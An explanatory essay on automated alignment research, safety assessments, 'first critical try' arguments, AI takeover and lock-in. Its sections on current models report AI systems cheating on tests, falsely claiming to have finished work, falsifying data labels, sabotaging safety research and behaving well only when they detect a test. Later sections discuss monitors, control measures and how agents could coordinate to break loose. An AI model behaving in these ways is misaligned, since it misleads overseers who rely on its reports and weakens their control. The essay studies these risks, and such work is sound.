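A company could put all its research agents to work on alignment and still get a wrong answer that everybody believes. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper about the bootstrapping plan, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this could happen even if none of the agents is scheming. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

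The plan could fail in three ways. Scheming agents could sabotage the research. The agents and their human colleagues could fail to find a way to align the next model, but they would know they had failed and could stop. Or they could find an apparent solution, miss its errors and release a misaligned model. Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on this last case. The developers would have a great deal of evidence and would think their confidence was reasoned, but a good outcome would still depend on luck.

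### What an overall safety assessment has to show

Each turn of the cycle ends with an overall safety assessment, which Bowkis and colleagues define as an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. It might be a safety case, a risk report or just one person's judgement. Before anyone releases the agent, the assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 of the 100 days for which she gave a 30 per cent chance of rain. She learns the next day whether it rained and can adjust her forecasts. AI developers have only a few models to compare, and may never learn whether a model that behaved well was scheming.

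Mistakes can also carry over from one assessment to the next. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, so if the company was wrong about Fable 5, it was probably wrong about Opus 5 too.

Developers most want to know whether a powerful AI would take over if it had a real chance, but they can't measure this directly without giving it one. They therefore use proxies, such as tests of honesty, signals from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models that they have misaligned on purpose. They then have to judge how much these proxies reveal about the AI they want to release.

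The same measurement can support opposite conclusions. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did. This makes the newer model's good behaviour more convincing if it was worse at noticing tests, but less convincing if it noticed them and kept quiet.

### Tasks that are hard to check

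Research tasks range from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as writing code that has to run, has a clear test of success. A fuzzy task has no such test, and experts may reasonably disagree about the result. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, almost everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one.

Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. A company could reduce random errors by asking twenty reviewers and going with the majority, but reviewers who share a mistaken idea will all approve the same mistake.

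One historical example of an unnoticed error is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves must travel through. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. They could correct the error because they could test their ideas, and nothing terrible happened in the meantime. Psychology, where ideas are harder to test, has corrected its errors less well. Alignment research is in a worse position than either field, because people might discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after releasing a misaligned AI.

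The most important hard-to-check tasks are deciding what a proxy shows, combining many pieces of evidence, and choosing which research to pursue. Claude Opus 4.8 did badly at choosing research when it had to write whole papers. Work that looks well defined also requires judgement. An agent that searches another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation, how to interpret an ambiguous response, and what to report.

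At first, people would set the targets and write the assessments. Later, AI agents would also invent the methods and measures, and people would be more like a funding body reading the results of a grant. If an agent invented a measure with a hidden flaw, every study that tried to improve scores on that measure would inherit the flaw.

### How often present models cheat

Bowkis and colleagues cite findings that, on impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the GPT-5.5 figure comes from Apollo Research, which measured 7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 10 per cent for GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo saw no deception by GPT-5.5 in its other tests of covert action.

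Clear instructions can greatly reduce cheating. The blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reports that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both cheated 45 per cent of the time by default. Telling them not to cheat lowered the rate to 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.7, but only to 37.5 per cent for Opus 4.6.

OpenAI published much better figures for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On difficult or impossible hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the authorised target in 48.2 per cent of cases, while Astra never did. On a test for misleading claims about a model's own abilities, Astra scored 4.2 per cent and Sol 12.2 per cent. The improvement is real, but these tests measure different faults from the earlier ones, so they don't show that false reports of success have disappeared.

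Apollo was also cautious about its own results for Astra. Transformer quotes it as saying that the low rates of misbehaviour were not "substantial evidence" either way, because the model noticed tests more often. Another post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, says that Apollo caught Astra falsifying data labels in 0.17 per cent of runs of a simulated research task, the kind of work an automated alignment researcher would do.

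In the tests with impossible tasks, the testers know in advance that any claim of success is false. People who ask an agent to do alignment research wouldn't have this advantage, because they would be asking partly because they don't know whether a solution exists.

### Why an AI's errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers also make errors that nobody notices. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors by AI researchers may be harder to spot.

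Optimisation pressure is the most worrying cause of unnoticed failure. Developers train agents to produce work that human reviewers approve of, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose an agent's work contains 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90 per cent, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10 per cent. They find 50 errors and miss 50. If training stops the agent from making the errors they found, 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones remain. At the next review they find about nine and may think the work is more than five times better, but the number of errors they miss has fallen only from 50 to about 41.

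Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make and no reviewer would think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file with "scheming test" in its name, revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. Other leaks would be harder to see, because models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from clues that people miss.

Agents are also more likely than people to make the same errors, because copies of a model have had exactly the same training, while human researchers have different teachers and habits. A monitor that is another copy of the same model, as in the experiments with Opus 4.8, may share the agents' blind spots.

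Agents can also produce far more research than people. Reviewers who have to get through it quickly will check each piece less carefully, and a larger body of evidence can contain more hidden connections. Finally, a solution for superintelligence might depend on concepts or arguments that people can't follow, however long they spend checking.

These are reasons to expect hidden errors, but Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how common they are. Some of the problems have partial remedies. A company could ask a competitor's model to review its agents' work, although models from different companies still learn from much the same human text. An AI reviewer whose habits are very unlike people's might also notice human errors that people overlook.

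### Ten reassuring studies

An overall safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study behind it was done well. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten assume that training selects one of the characters a model has learned to imitate. If this theory of how models behave is false, all ten may mislead in the same way.

If a model is scheming in 1,000 of 2,000 equally likely cases, the risk of scheming starts at 50 per cent. If a model that isn't scheming passes every study and a scheming one has a 50 per cent chance of passing each, every pass halves the odds that the model is scheming.

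- **Independent studies.** A scheming model passes all ten in about one of its 1,000 cases, since 1,000 / 2^10 is about 1. The other 1,000 models all pass. The remaining risk is 1 / 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent.
- **A shared assumption.** Suppose the assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false, in which case the studies show nothing and every model passes. Scheming models then pass in the 100 cases where the assumption is false and in about one other. The remaining risk is 101 / 1,101, or about 9 per cent.

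Anyone who treated the studies as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about ninety. Ten more studies of the same kind would hardly help, because the 100 bad cases would remain. Testing the assumption would help much more. If the developers could reduce the chance that it is false to 1 per cent, the risk would also fall to about 1 per cent. They could also base the studies on different assumptions. If five studies relied on one assumption and five on an unrelated one, and each assumption had a 10 per cent chance of being false, the risk would be about 1.6 per cent.

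Engineers already use networks of probabilities to map which pieces of evidence depend on each other, and Bowkis and colleagues think this could help. But the map includes only connections somebody has thought of. New connections can also appear suddenly, such as when the next model gains an ability that all ten studies assumed it lacked. Developers could instead rely on a few key studies, which are easier to combine, but they would have to trust whoever picked them, possibly an AI agent.

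The risk also builds up from one generation to the next. If each handover is 99 per cent reliable, the chance that ten in a row all go well is about 90 per cent. At 95 per cent reliability, it is about 60 per cent. If reliability starts at 99 per cent and falls by one point with each handover, as the agents become more capable than their human reviewers, the chance is about 57 per cent.

Shared assumptions have the opposite effect here. If the whole 5 per cent risk came from one assumption shared by all ten assessments, the chain would succeed 95 per cent of the time, because the assumption would be true for every handover or for none. But if it were false, the first handover would go wrong and every later assessment would contain the same mistake.

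### Two proposed remedies

More training on human approval would not solve the problem, because people approve of the wrong things on these tasks. Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives and think both have serious gaps.

AI-run alignment research could fail unnoticed if an agent's skills don't generalise. Developers train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill to carry over to tasks that they can't. For example, they may want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Since they can't easily score such designs, they train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that does this well has probably learned a lot about why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests actually measure politeness, the agent has learned to predict that instead of honesty.

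The developers also can't confirm that the skill has carried over unless they can score the harder task, which was the original difficulty, or have a theory that predicts how training carries over to new situations. OpenAI's chief scientist says that nobody has a satisfactory one. Models already do well at fuzzy tasks such as writing, as optimists sometimes point out, but Bowkis and colleagues reply that developers could train models on writing directly because people are fairly good judges of it.

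The other remedy, scalable oversight, improves the judging, usually by breaking a hard judgement into parts that people can check. In a debate, for example, two AIs argue for opposite conclusions, and a person may need to settle only the decisive step. This suits arguments structured like mathematical proofs, where one bad step invalidates the whole argument.

A safety assessment is harder to break up. Some of the parts are still fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a small, purposely misaligned model reveals about a much larger one. People also have to combine the probabilities from each part, which can depend on one another, as they do in the ten studies. Bowkis and colleagues say that no existing method does this satisfactorily.

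Splitting a judgement into parts is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. Researchers could investigate this with tasks that are easy for experts and hard for other people, by giving non-experts various kinds of AI help and comparing their verdicts with the experts'.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so people have less to check and fewer connections to work out. A second agent would test the new studies by trying to predict the original conclusions from them. This would catch a bad summary, but not mistakes in the original research that the summary faithfully repeats.

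### Whether alignment is harder to check than other research

Carlsmith takes comfort that AI's work is hard to check in other fields too. Companies want AI to design products, plan business strategies and look for cures for cancer, and it is often hard to tell quickly whether such work is good. Models that flatter users or cheat on tests also slow down capabilities research. Companies therefore have strong commercial reasons to find better ways of checking AI's work, and alignment researchers could use many of those methods.

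He also points out that people judge work by its source as well as its content. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because he doubts that the suspect could have made up such a good story. Similarly, developers who understood how an agent worked and what it was trying to do could rely less on reviewing its papers. This is a good reply to worries about deception, but it helps less with the errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe, because an agent can try its best and still be wrong.

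Carlsmith also suggests experiments that could improve how researchers check conceptual work. Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields could reproduce them with its help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people spot them. They could also test forecasting methods on a model trained only on data from before a certain date.

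Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments, so the disagreement is mainly about how much these experiments can achieve. Each experiment needs a known answer to compare its results with. If a method worked for string theory, that would be some reason to trust it with a safety assessment, but the developers would again be relying on the method to generalise. Carlsmith accepts that somebody will still have to combine the evidence into a judgement of the risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this for the first good automated researcher without needing major advances that nobody can test.

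The main weakness in the comparison is that capabilities research gets clearer feedback. Researchers can measure a model's programming skill by giving it a set of problems and counting how many it solves. If a new training method fails, the company loses time and money and tries again. Carlsmith himself warns there may be no second try after a serious flaw in a safety case. He also thinks companies may automate AI research well before they automate sciences such as biology, so help from those fields could come too late.

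Measurements of ability can be misleading too. Cursor, a programming software company, found that Opus 4.8's pass rate on a set of programming problems fell from 91.2 to 82.0 per cent under stricter conditions. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, got a result of either 11 or 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted the cheating.

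These errors are large, but Cursor could find its error by rerunning the test, and customers will eventually notice if a model programs badly. A company has no comparably safe way to learn that its model is scheming. AI may therefore get good at improving AI before it gets good at checking whether AI is safe, and the bootstrapping plan depends on the checks keeping up with the improvements.

### Whether alignment can be solved once and for all

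Even a correct assessment may not stay correct. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, published in November, denies that people can solve alignment once and then rely on the solution. He makes three claims:

- Alignment has no fixed target, because people want different things and change their minds, partly through using AI.
- Even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex AI will meet it in every situation.
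- Even an AI that met it could do harm through its interactions with other AIs and with human institutions.

The second claim bears most directly on safety assessments. Großmann cites mathematical proofs that no procedure can check every possible program for certain kinds of behaviour, and that even simple properties of neural networks can be extremely hard to verify. He acknowledges that these results concern the worst case and that people may be able to verify a particular system for a narrow purpose. The proofs are therefore good evidence that no certificate could cover every system and situation, but they don't rule out building an AI that is in fact reliably aligned.

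He also replies to people who think approximate alignment is good enough. He agrees that it is for many uses, but points out that a model with one serious failure per million uses will fail seriously about ten times a day if people use it ten million times a day.

Automated research would use many copies working together, and an assessment of one agent may also not hold for a group. In one study that Großmann cites, organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. The models had all been trained to follow Claude's constitution. He grants that neither this study nor similar ones showed that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

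Großmann's first claim is less of a problem if the aim is only to prevent a catastrophe, since people who disagree about most values can still agree that AI should not kill or overpower them. He answers that nobody can identify every route to catastrophe in advance. That is a good answer for harms that develop gradually through markets and institutions, but a weaker one for scheming, which developers can define fairly clearly even though they struggle to detect it.

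He concludes that safety requires continuous monitoring and adaptation, and that institutions should prepare for harm now rather than wait for a solution that may never come. If he is right, monitoring would have to continue even after the last handover in the bootstrapping plan, and it would protect people only from failures they notice while they can still act.

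## Whether a failure could be corrected afterwards

People have made most technologies safe by watching them fail. The pioneers of flight jumped off hilltops in their machines without a complete theory of flight. Some of them died, but others studied the crashes and changed the designs until they had a plane they could control. This method works only if somebody is left who can build the next machine. A superintelligence that killed everybody, or took over, would leave nobody able to do that.

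### The first critical try

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that most of the danger comes from being unable to correct a failure afterwards. People have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first occasion on which a misaligned AI could cause a failure beyond repair. He doesn't think the problem is unsolvable, and thinks people would find out within a century which ideas worked if they could go back four years every time an AI destroyed the world. As it is, they can learn a lot from weaker systems, but they can't learn from a failure that kills them.

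Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the argument again in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Adler's review quotes a passage describing a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everybody or to stop people changing its goals. After it, the AI must never try to kill everybody, because it would succeed. Engineers can test their methods only before the gap, but will depend on them after it.

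The argument has three premises:

- There is a point beyond which a failure is permanent.
- Conditions beyond that point differ from those in which people tested their methods.
- The differences are large enough to make the methods fail.

A parachutist's first jump fits the first two premises, because a fatal mistake is permanent and no practice on the ground is quite like falling out of a plane. Most first jumps still go well, so Yudkowsky's conclusion depends heavily on the claim that the differences between practice and the real attempt will make the methods fail.

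Tests will almost certainly differ from the real situation, since a test has to be safe and the real situation isn't. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares the problem to deciding whom to trust with a billion dollars by lending people ten dollars. Someone who returns the ten dollars may be honest, or may have seen that it wasn't worth stealing. A scheming AI that can't yet take over has a similar reason to behave well.

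It is less clear whether the differences would break the methods. *AGI Ruin* gives two main reasons to expect that they would. A more capable AI has options that never came up in training, and a problem that developers have fixed in a weak system may return in a strong one. Some problems may also appear late. Yudkowsky suggests that deception of the programmers might appear about midway among the problems, in which case about half of them would first appear in systems that were already deceptive. He admits that this is a guess made in ignorance, but it shows how deception could hide other problems.

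He also uses examples from space flight. NASA lost its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers can test a probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but they can't reproduce eleven months of weightlessness there.

In 1982 NASA sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could then receive no further updates, including one to undo the mistake. A failure in an AI's off switch or monitors could likewise prevent later corrections, because people need them to repair anything else.

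Yudkowsky chose these examples because they were failures, so they don't show how often first attempts fail. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before the update. But NASA understood the physics of its probes far better than anyone understands what goes on inside a large AI model, so the comparison is more worrying for AI.

### What has to go right the first time

Having only one try isn't alarming in itself. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is betting that it isn't poisoned. They couldn't learn from losing that bet, but they are very unlikely to lose it. People also sometimes succeed at very hard things on the first attempt, such as landing on the moon, because safer attempts have taught them enough. Carlsmith thinks the core worry is that this won't be possible with AI.

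He adds that a critical try can succeed even if nobody has solved the problem. Suppose developers release a model without knowing whether it is scheming. If their training method never produces scheming models, any version they released would have been safe, but they would still have taken a reckless gamble and been lucky.

To work out what has to go right, Carlsmith asks when people first depend on what AI *chooses* to do, because it could take over if it tried. He calls this position a decisive strategic advantage, and describes four forms of it:

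- One agent could take over without help from any other AI.
- A group of agents could take over by working together, and they are able to coordinate.
- A group of agents could push people out of power without coordinating, if they all seized power within a short period.
- The same thing could happen over a long period, if people failed to regain control after each attempt.

If one agent could take over alone, everybody's safety would depend on that agent's motives. Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep power spread out and defences strong so that no agent is ever able to do this. A single misaligned agent that tried to take over would then fail, and people could learn from the attempt.

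People may need other powerful AIs to restrain one that goes wrong. They might use one to defend computer networks against an AI hacker and another to check work that no human can follow. But these AIs might be able to take over together even if none of them could do so alone. Carlsmith suggests relying partly on AI that isn't an agent, on tools that people can fully verify, and on keeping AI agents from communicating privately. He thinks preventing coordination could be an important defence against AI that is only somewhat superhuman, but doubts that it would work for long against much more capable systems.

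Keeping agents apart also doesn't stop them from acting at the same time. A war might give many of them a good opportunity at once, or they might see one agent rebel and join in. The danger depends partly on how quickly people can respond. Suppose three agents each break loose on a random day of the same year, and people lose control only if all three are loose at once. If it takes a week to contain an agent, the chance of losing control is about 0.1 per cent. If it takes six months, the chance is 50 per cent. But if a war prompts all three to break loose on the same day, people lose control even if they can contain each agent within a week.

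Critical tries can also concern an AI's capabilities, not only its motives. Developers who release a model because they think it is too weak to take over may not be able to correct the mistake if they are wrong. Anthropic relies partly on such a judgement when it cites its models' limited skill at covert action in its assessments.

There may also be no clear moment at which an AI becomes able to take over. Each new system might have a better chance of succeeding than the last, so people might not know they were making the first critical try. If it went well, they would face another with the next, more powerful system.

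### Whether earlier failures teach enough

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can still learn from experiments and failures before it. Weaker systems should show similar problems earlier, when those problems do less damage and people can still study them. Before any AI can design the microscopic machines that kill everybody in Yudkowsky's scenarios, developers will have trained others that can do slightly less impressive things. An AI that hid its abilities while waiting for an opportunity would tend not to survive training, because training favours systems that do impressive work. Developers will also keep training AI as it improves, so their methods don't have to carry over from a weak system to a far stronger one in a single step.

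Christiano has been largely right about deception so far. Researchers have caught current models acting covertly, cheating and even sabotaging safety research while the models were still too weak to take over. But finding a problem early helps only if people can tell whether they have fixed it. Christiano argues that failing to solve deception would doom people whatever other problems remain, and that solving it would let them study those problems. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's point about hidden problems, but it is less helpful if developers wrongly believe they have solved deception, as they might with a model that is good at recognising tests.

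Christiano still thinks AI could permanently take power in an abrupt coup, with little chance for people to resist. Companies can probably also sell useful AI without solving alignment, so they may not have to solve it until it is too late. An aircraft maker whose planes keep crashing soon loses its customers, but an AI company could have satisfied customers right up to the coup. He therefore thinks that needing to succeed on the first critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one less.

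In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky replies that he never denied people could learn from smaller AIs, but he doubts they can learn *enough*. His example is France, which learned real lessons from the First World War but not the one it needed in 1940. It built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that he thinks would easily have stopped the Germans in the earlier war. Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest instead. French commanders had expected the crossing to take at least three days, and more probably a week, which would have given them time to move their troops.

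Commenters on the essay point out that Germany also had only one try, and won. One asks whether an AI's first attempt to take over might fail for the same reason that people's first attempt to align a superintelligence might. This is a fair objection, since an AI can't rehearse taking over the world either. But another commenter doubts that defeating one attempt would prevent others for long. People would have to defeat every attempt, since a single success would be enough for an AI to take over.

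### Many small steps

Critics of the 2025 book focus on the single large gap it describes. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replaces that gap with many small steps, a version of bootstrapping. It starts with an agent that developers can trust with research tasks that would take a human expert a year. The developers ask this agent to train a successor for two-year tasks. Many copies of the first agent could work together to score the successor, or they could ask it to forecast past events while withholding the outcomes. The amount of checking therefore grows with the AI's ability.

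Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the book that an AI capable of aligning a superintelligence would be too capable to trust. Their critic thinks a one-year researcher would be capable enough to start the process, and sees no reason to be confident that it would scheme. This shows that the book is too certain of disaster, but not that the process would work. One commenter asks how developers could tell whether the first researcher's changes to a successor made things better or merely helped it evade oversight.

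Collier, who reviewed the book in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, thinks people might well be fine because progress will be gradual, and that the book doesn't address this adequately. In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, she suggests that the real disagreement is whether gradual progress gives people more than one try. It does give them more tries at aligning AI, but some system, or group of systems, would still be the first whose failure would be permanent, and the earlier tries help only as far as their lessons apply to it.

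Another way to get more tries is to catch misaligned models before they do serious harm. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* compares this to the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutters. Developers may not be able to align a model reliably, but they might be able to notice and correct failures. Adler considers a similar plan, in which developers detect the failure and switch the system off before it can escape. He objects that this plan must itself work the first time it matters, though he is torn, because he feels it should be possible to add some protection this way. He is right on both points. Detecting misalignment may be easier than preventing it, and several different safeguards may catch what one would miss, but at least one of them has to work on the model that could take over.

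### How much time there is between steps

Small steps are less useful if they come too quickly. Suppose developers need six months to understand a failure and find a remedy. If AI's ability, on some measure, doubles every year, then by the time the remedy is ready, the newest systems will be about 1.4 times as capable as the one that failed. If ability doubles every month, they will be 64 times as capable, and the remedy may no longer apply. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid progress would by default leave no time for long deliberation and slow trial and error.

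Gradual progress isn't necessarily slow. As Yudkowsky points out, the German army crossed the border one battalion after another, but France couldn't rebuild the Maginot Line between battalions. But even a few years might help a lot. A commenter on *The Problem* estimates that a three-year period with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely. This is one person's guess, but it seems right that such a period would lower the risk, provided developers use the time to study those systems and not only to build the next ones.

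The speed of AI progress also affects whether a single AI could take over. If progress is slow, a company two months ahead has an AI only slightly better than its rivals', and the rest of the world can probably resist it. If progress is very fast, a two-month lead might be decisive. Slower progress gives people more time to correct mistakes and makes it less likely that a single mistake would let an AI take over.

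### Three kinds of permanent failure

A disaster can be terrible without being permanent. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed many people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. Nobody could undo that harm, but physicists could correct their predictions before the next test.

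An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what the future could have held. Extinction is the clearest case, because nobody is left to recover. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would be a terrible disaster, but the survivors could rebuild. This distinction matters so much to Yudkowsky that in *AGI Ruin* he says he would accept an AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, if it could carry out a task powerful enough to prevent extinction.

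People could also survive but permanently lose power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that AI agents with the wrong goals could have reason to seek power over people, because power is useful for almost any goal. His argument has a separate premise that losing power this way would be an existential catastrophe. Separating this premise is sensible, because people might live comfortably under AI rule, much as pets do under ours, and readers may disagree about how bad that would be. But people could no longer change their situation if the AI treated them badly.

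Some losses of power can be reversed. If an AI seized a data centre, engineers might cut off the electricity and regain control within days. Even France's defeat in 1940 was reversed when its allies drove the Germans out four years later. Humanity as a whole would have no allies to rescue it. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about critical tries fears that humanity might also lose power without an attack, by gradually handing decisions to AI until it could no longer take them back. People might then see no obvious failure while they could still respond.

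The remaining possibility is lock-in, in which a regime or an AI fixes its values for an extremely long time. Dictatorships have so far ended because dictators die, successors want different things, officials rebel or foreign powers intervene. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove most of these causes. A regime could store a detailed digital record of its values and correct any copying errors. It could then use AI systems, which don't age, to enforce those values, and check each new system against the record. With enough power to defeat any rival, it might last for millions or even trillions of years.

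They argued that this would be technically possible, not that it was likely. A regime would still have to align its AI systems well enough to keep them loyal, and become too strong to overthrow. Lock-in doesn't require a misaligned AI. A dictator who solved the control problem could use perfectly obedient AI to stay in power, and people with good intentions could lock in a moral mistake they hadn't recognised.

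## Why a record without disaster is weak evidence of safety

So far, no AI has killed everyone or permanently taken power, and nearly all the work people give to AI ends harmlessly. This record is evidence that the next system will be safe too, but it is weaker evidence than most people suppose, partly for statistical reasons and partly because people misread near misses.

### What a run of successes proves

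Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually ask at what p a run this good would happen only one time in twenty. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* A surgeon who has performed a new operation 100 times without a death can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the death rate is below about 3 per cent. To say that it is below 1 in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 operations without a death.

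The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. Engineers can calculate what load a bridge will bear, so they don't need to test 30,000 bridges before people drive over one. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a trained model will behave in new situations, so they have to rely more on the number of trials without disaster.

The count also covers only trials like the ones already made. If the surgeon switches to a different operation, her count starts again from zero. An AI developer makes this kind of change with every new model, and sometimes by giving an old model new tools or longer tasks. The earlier trials are still some evidence if the new situation resembles the old one, but the number of trials doesn't show how close the resemblance is. For the first critical try, n is 0 and the formula gives no limit.

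An AI's trials may not be independent of one another. If a model behaves well because it recognises when it is being tested, it will pass 30,000 tests for the same reason, and those passes are hardly better evidence of safety than one.

### Disasters that leave no witnesses

A surgeon can count the patients she loses, but nobody would be left to count a disaster that killed everyone. Imagine 1,000 planets that each have a 1 per cent chance of extinction per century, and another 1,000 with a 50 per cent chance. After a century, about 990 of the low-risk planets and 500 of the high-risk ones would still have inhabitants. Historians on all 1,490 would find no extinction in their past, whatever their planet's risk had been.

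Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this blind spot the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper, which dealt mainly with natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period, and Q the chance that observers come through it. Among the histories that still contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in them is

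PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If the probability of a catastrophe (P) is 0.5 and the probability of surviving it (Q) is 0.1, the probability that survivors find one in their past is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9 per cent. Survivors who estimated the risk from that frequency would get 9 per cent when the true figure was 50 per cent. The error grows as the catastrophe becomes deadlier, and there is no error if everybody always survives (Q = 1).

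The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the supposed bias doesn't exist. The formula divides by the chance of survival, which treats survival as given. But survivors have learned that they survived, and this was more likely if the risk was low. Suppose someone on one of the 2,000 planets initially thinks hers is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. After a century of survival, she should put the chance that it is dangerous at 500 / 1,490, or about 34 per cent, and after ten centuries at about 0.1 per cent. An older example from the philosopher John Leslie supports Thomas. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen could never have observed the other outcome, but he would still be right to suspect that they meant to miss.

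Thomas's argument is convincing when it concerns only one planet. It is more contestable if a great many planets share the same unknown risk, because somebody would then survive to see a record without disaster whether the risk was high or low. Philosophers disagree about what a person can learn from her own existence in that case.

Much of what matters for AI doesn't depend on who is right about the anthropic shadow. Even if survival counts fully as evidence, the record may be too short to prove much. The world has gone 81 years since 1945 without another nuclear attack, but by the rule of three, that is still consistent with an annual risk as high as about 3.7 per cent. At that rate, the chance of lasting another 81 years would be only about one in twenty. Humanity has so far survived alongside AI systems too weak to take over, which would be little evidence about stronger ones even without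 any anthropic shadow. Both sides can also learn from smaller accidents and near misses, because people survive to study them.

### How near misses come to look like successes

Organisations often draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Shuttles had flown 24 earlier missions without losing anyone, which by the rule of three is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 12 per cent. NASA's managers put the rate at about 1 in 100,000. In an appendix to the official report, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that at that rate NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Working engineers gave him figures closer to 1 in 100. The shuttles went on to fly 135 missions in total, and two ended in disaster.

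NASA had warnings from several earlier flights, on which hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. On one flight the erosion went a third of the way to the point of failure, and NASA officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that a part with a safety factor bears its load undamaged. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. He compared relying on the earlier flights to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

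The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had not knowingly broken the rules, contrary to the popular explanation. When engineers found erosion in the booster seals, they studied it, found reasons to think it tolerable and recorded it as an acceptable risk through the proper channels. Then the next flight succeeded. Damage they had first seen as a departure from the design gradually became the standard for judging further damage. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather, but by then they were contradicting years of assessments they had contributed to.

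People seem to make this mistake even outside organisations. In 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reported experiments in which people had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms were more willing to take the risk, although the stated chance of damage was the same.

The margin was even smaller in a nuclear weapons accident in January 1961, when an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of the steps it would have gone through over a target. Parker Jones, a weapons safety specialist, wrote in a 1969 memo, since declassified, that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. The switch worked as a safeguard, but Jones thought a short circuit could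 credibly have bypassed it as the plane came apart, and he judged the bomb not safe enough for such flights. In a record of only accidental nuclear explosions, that day looks the same as a day when no bombers flew.

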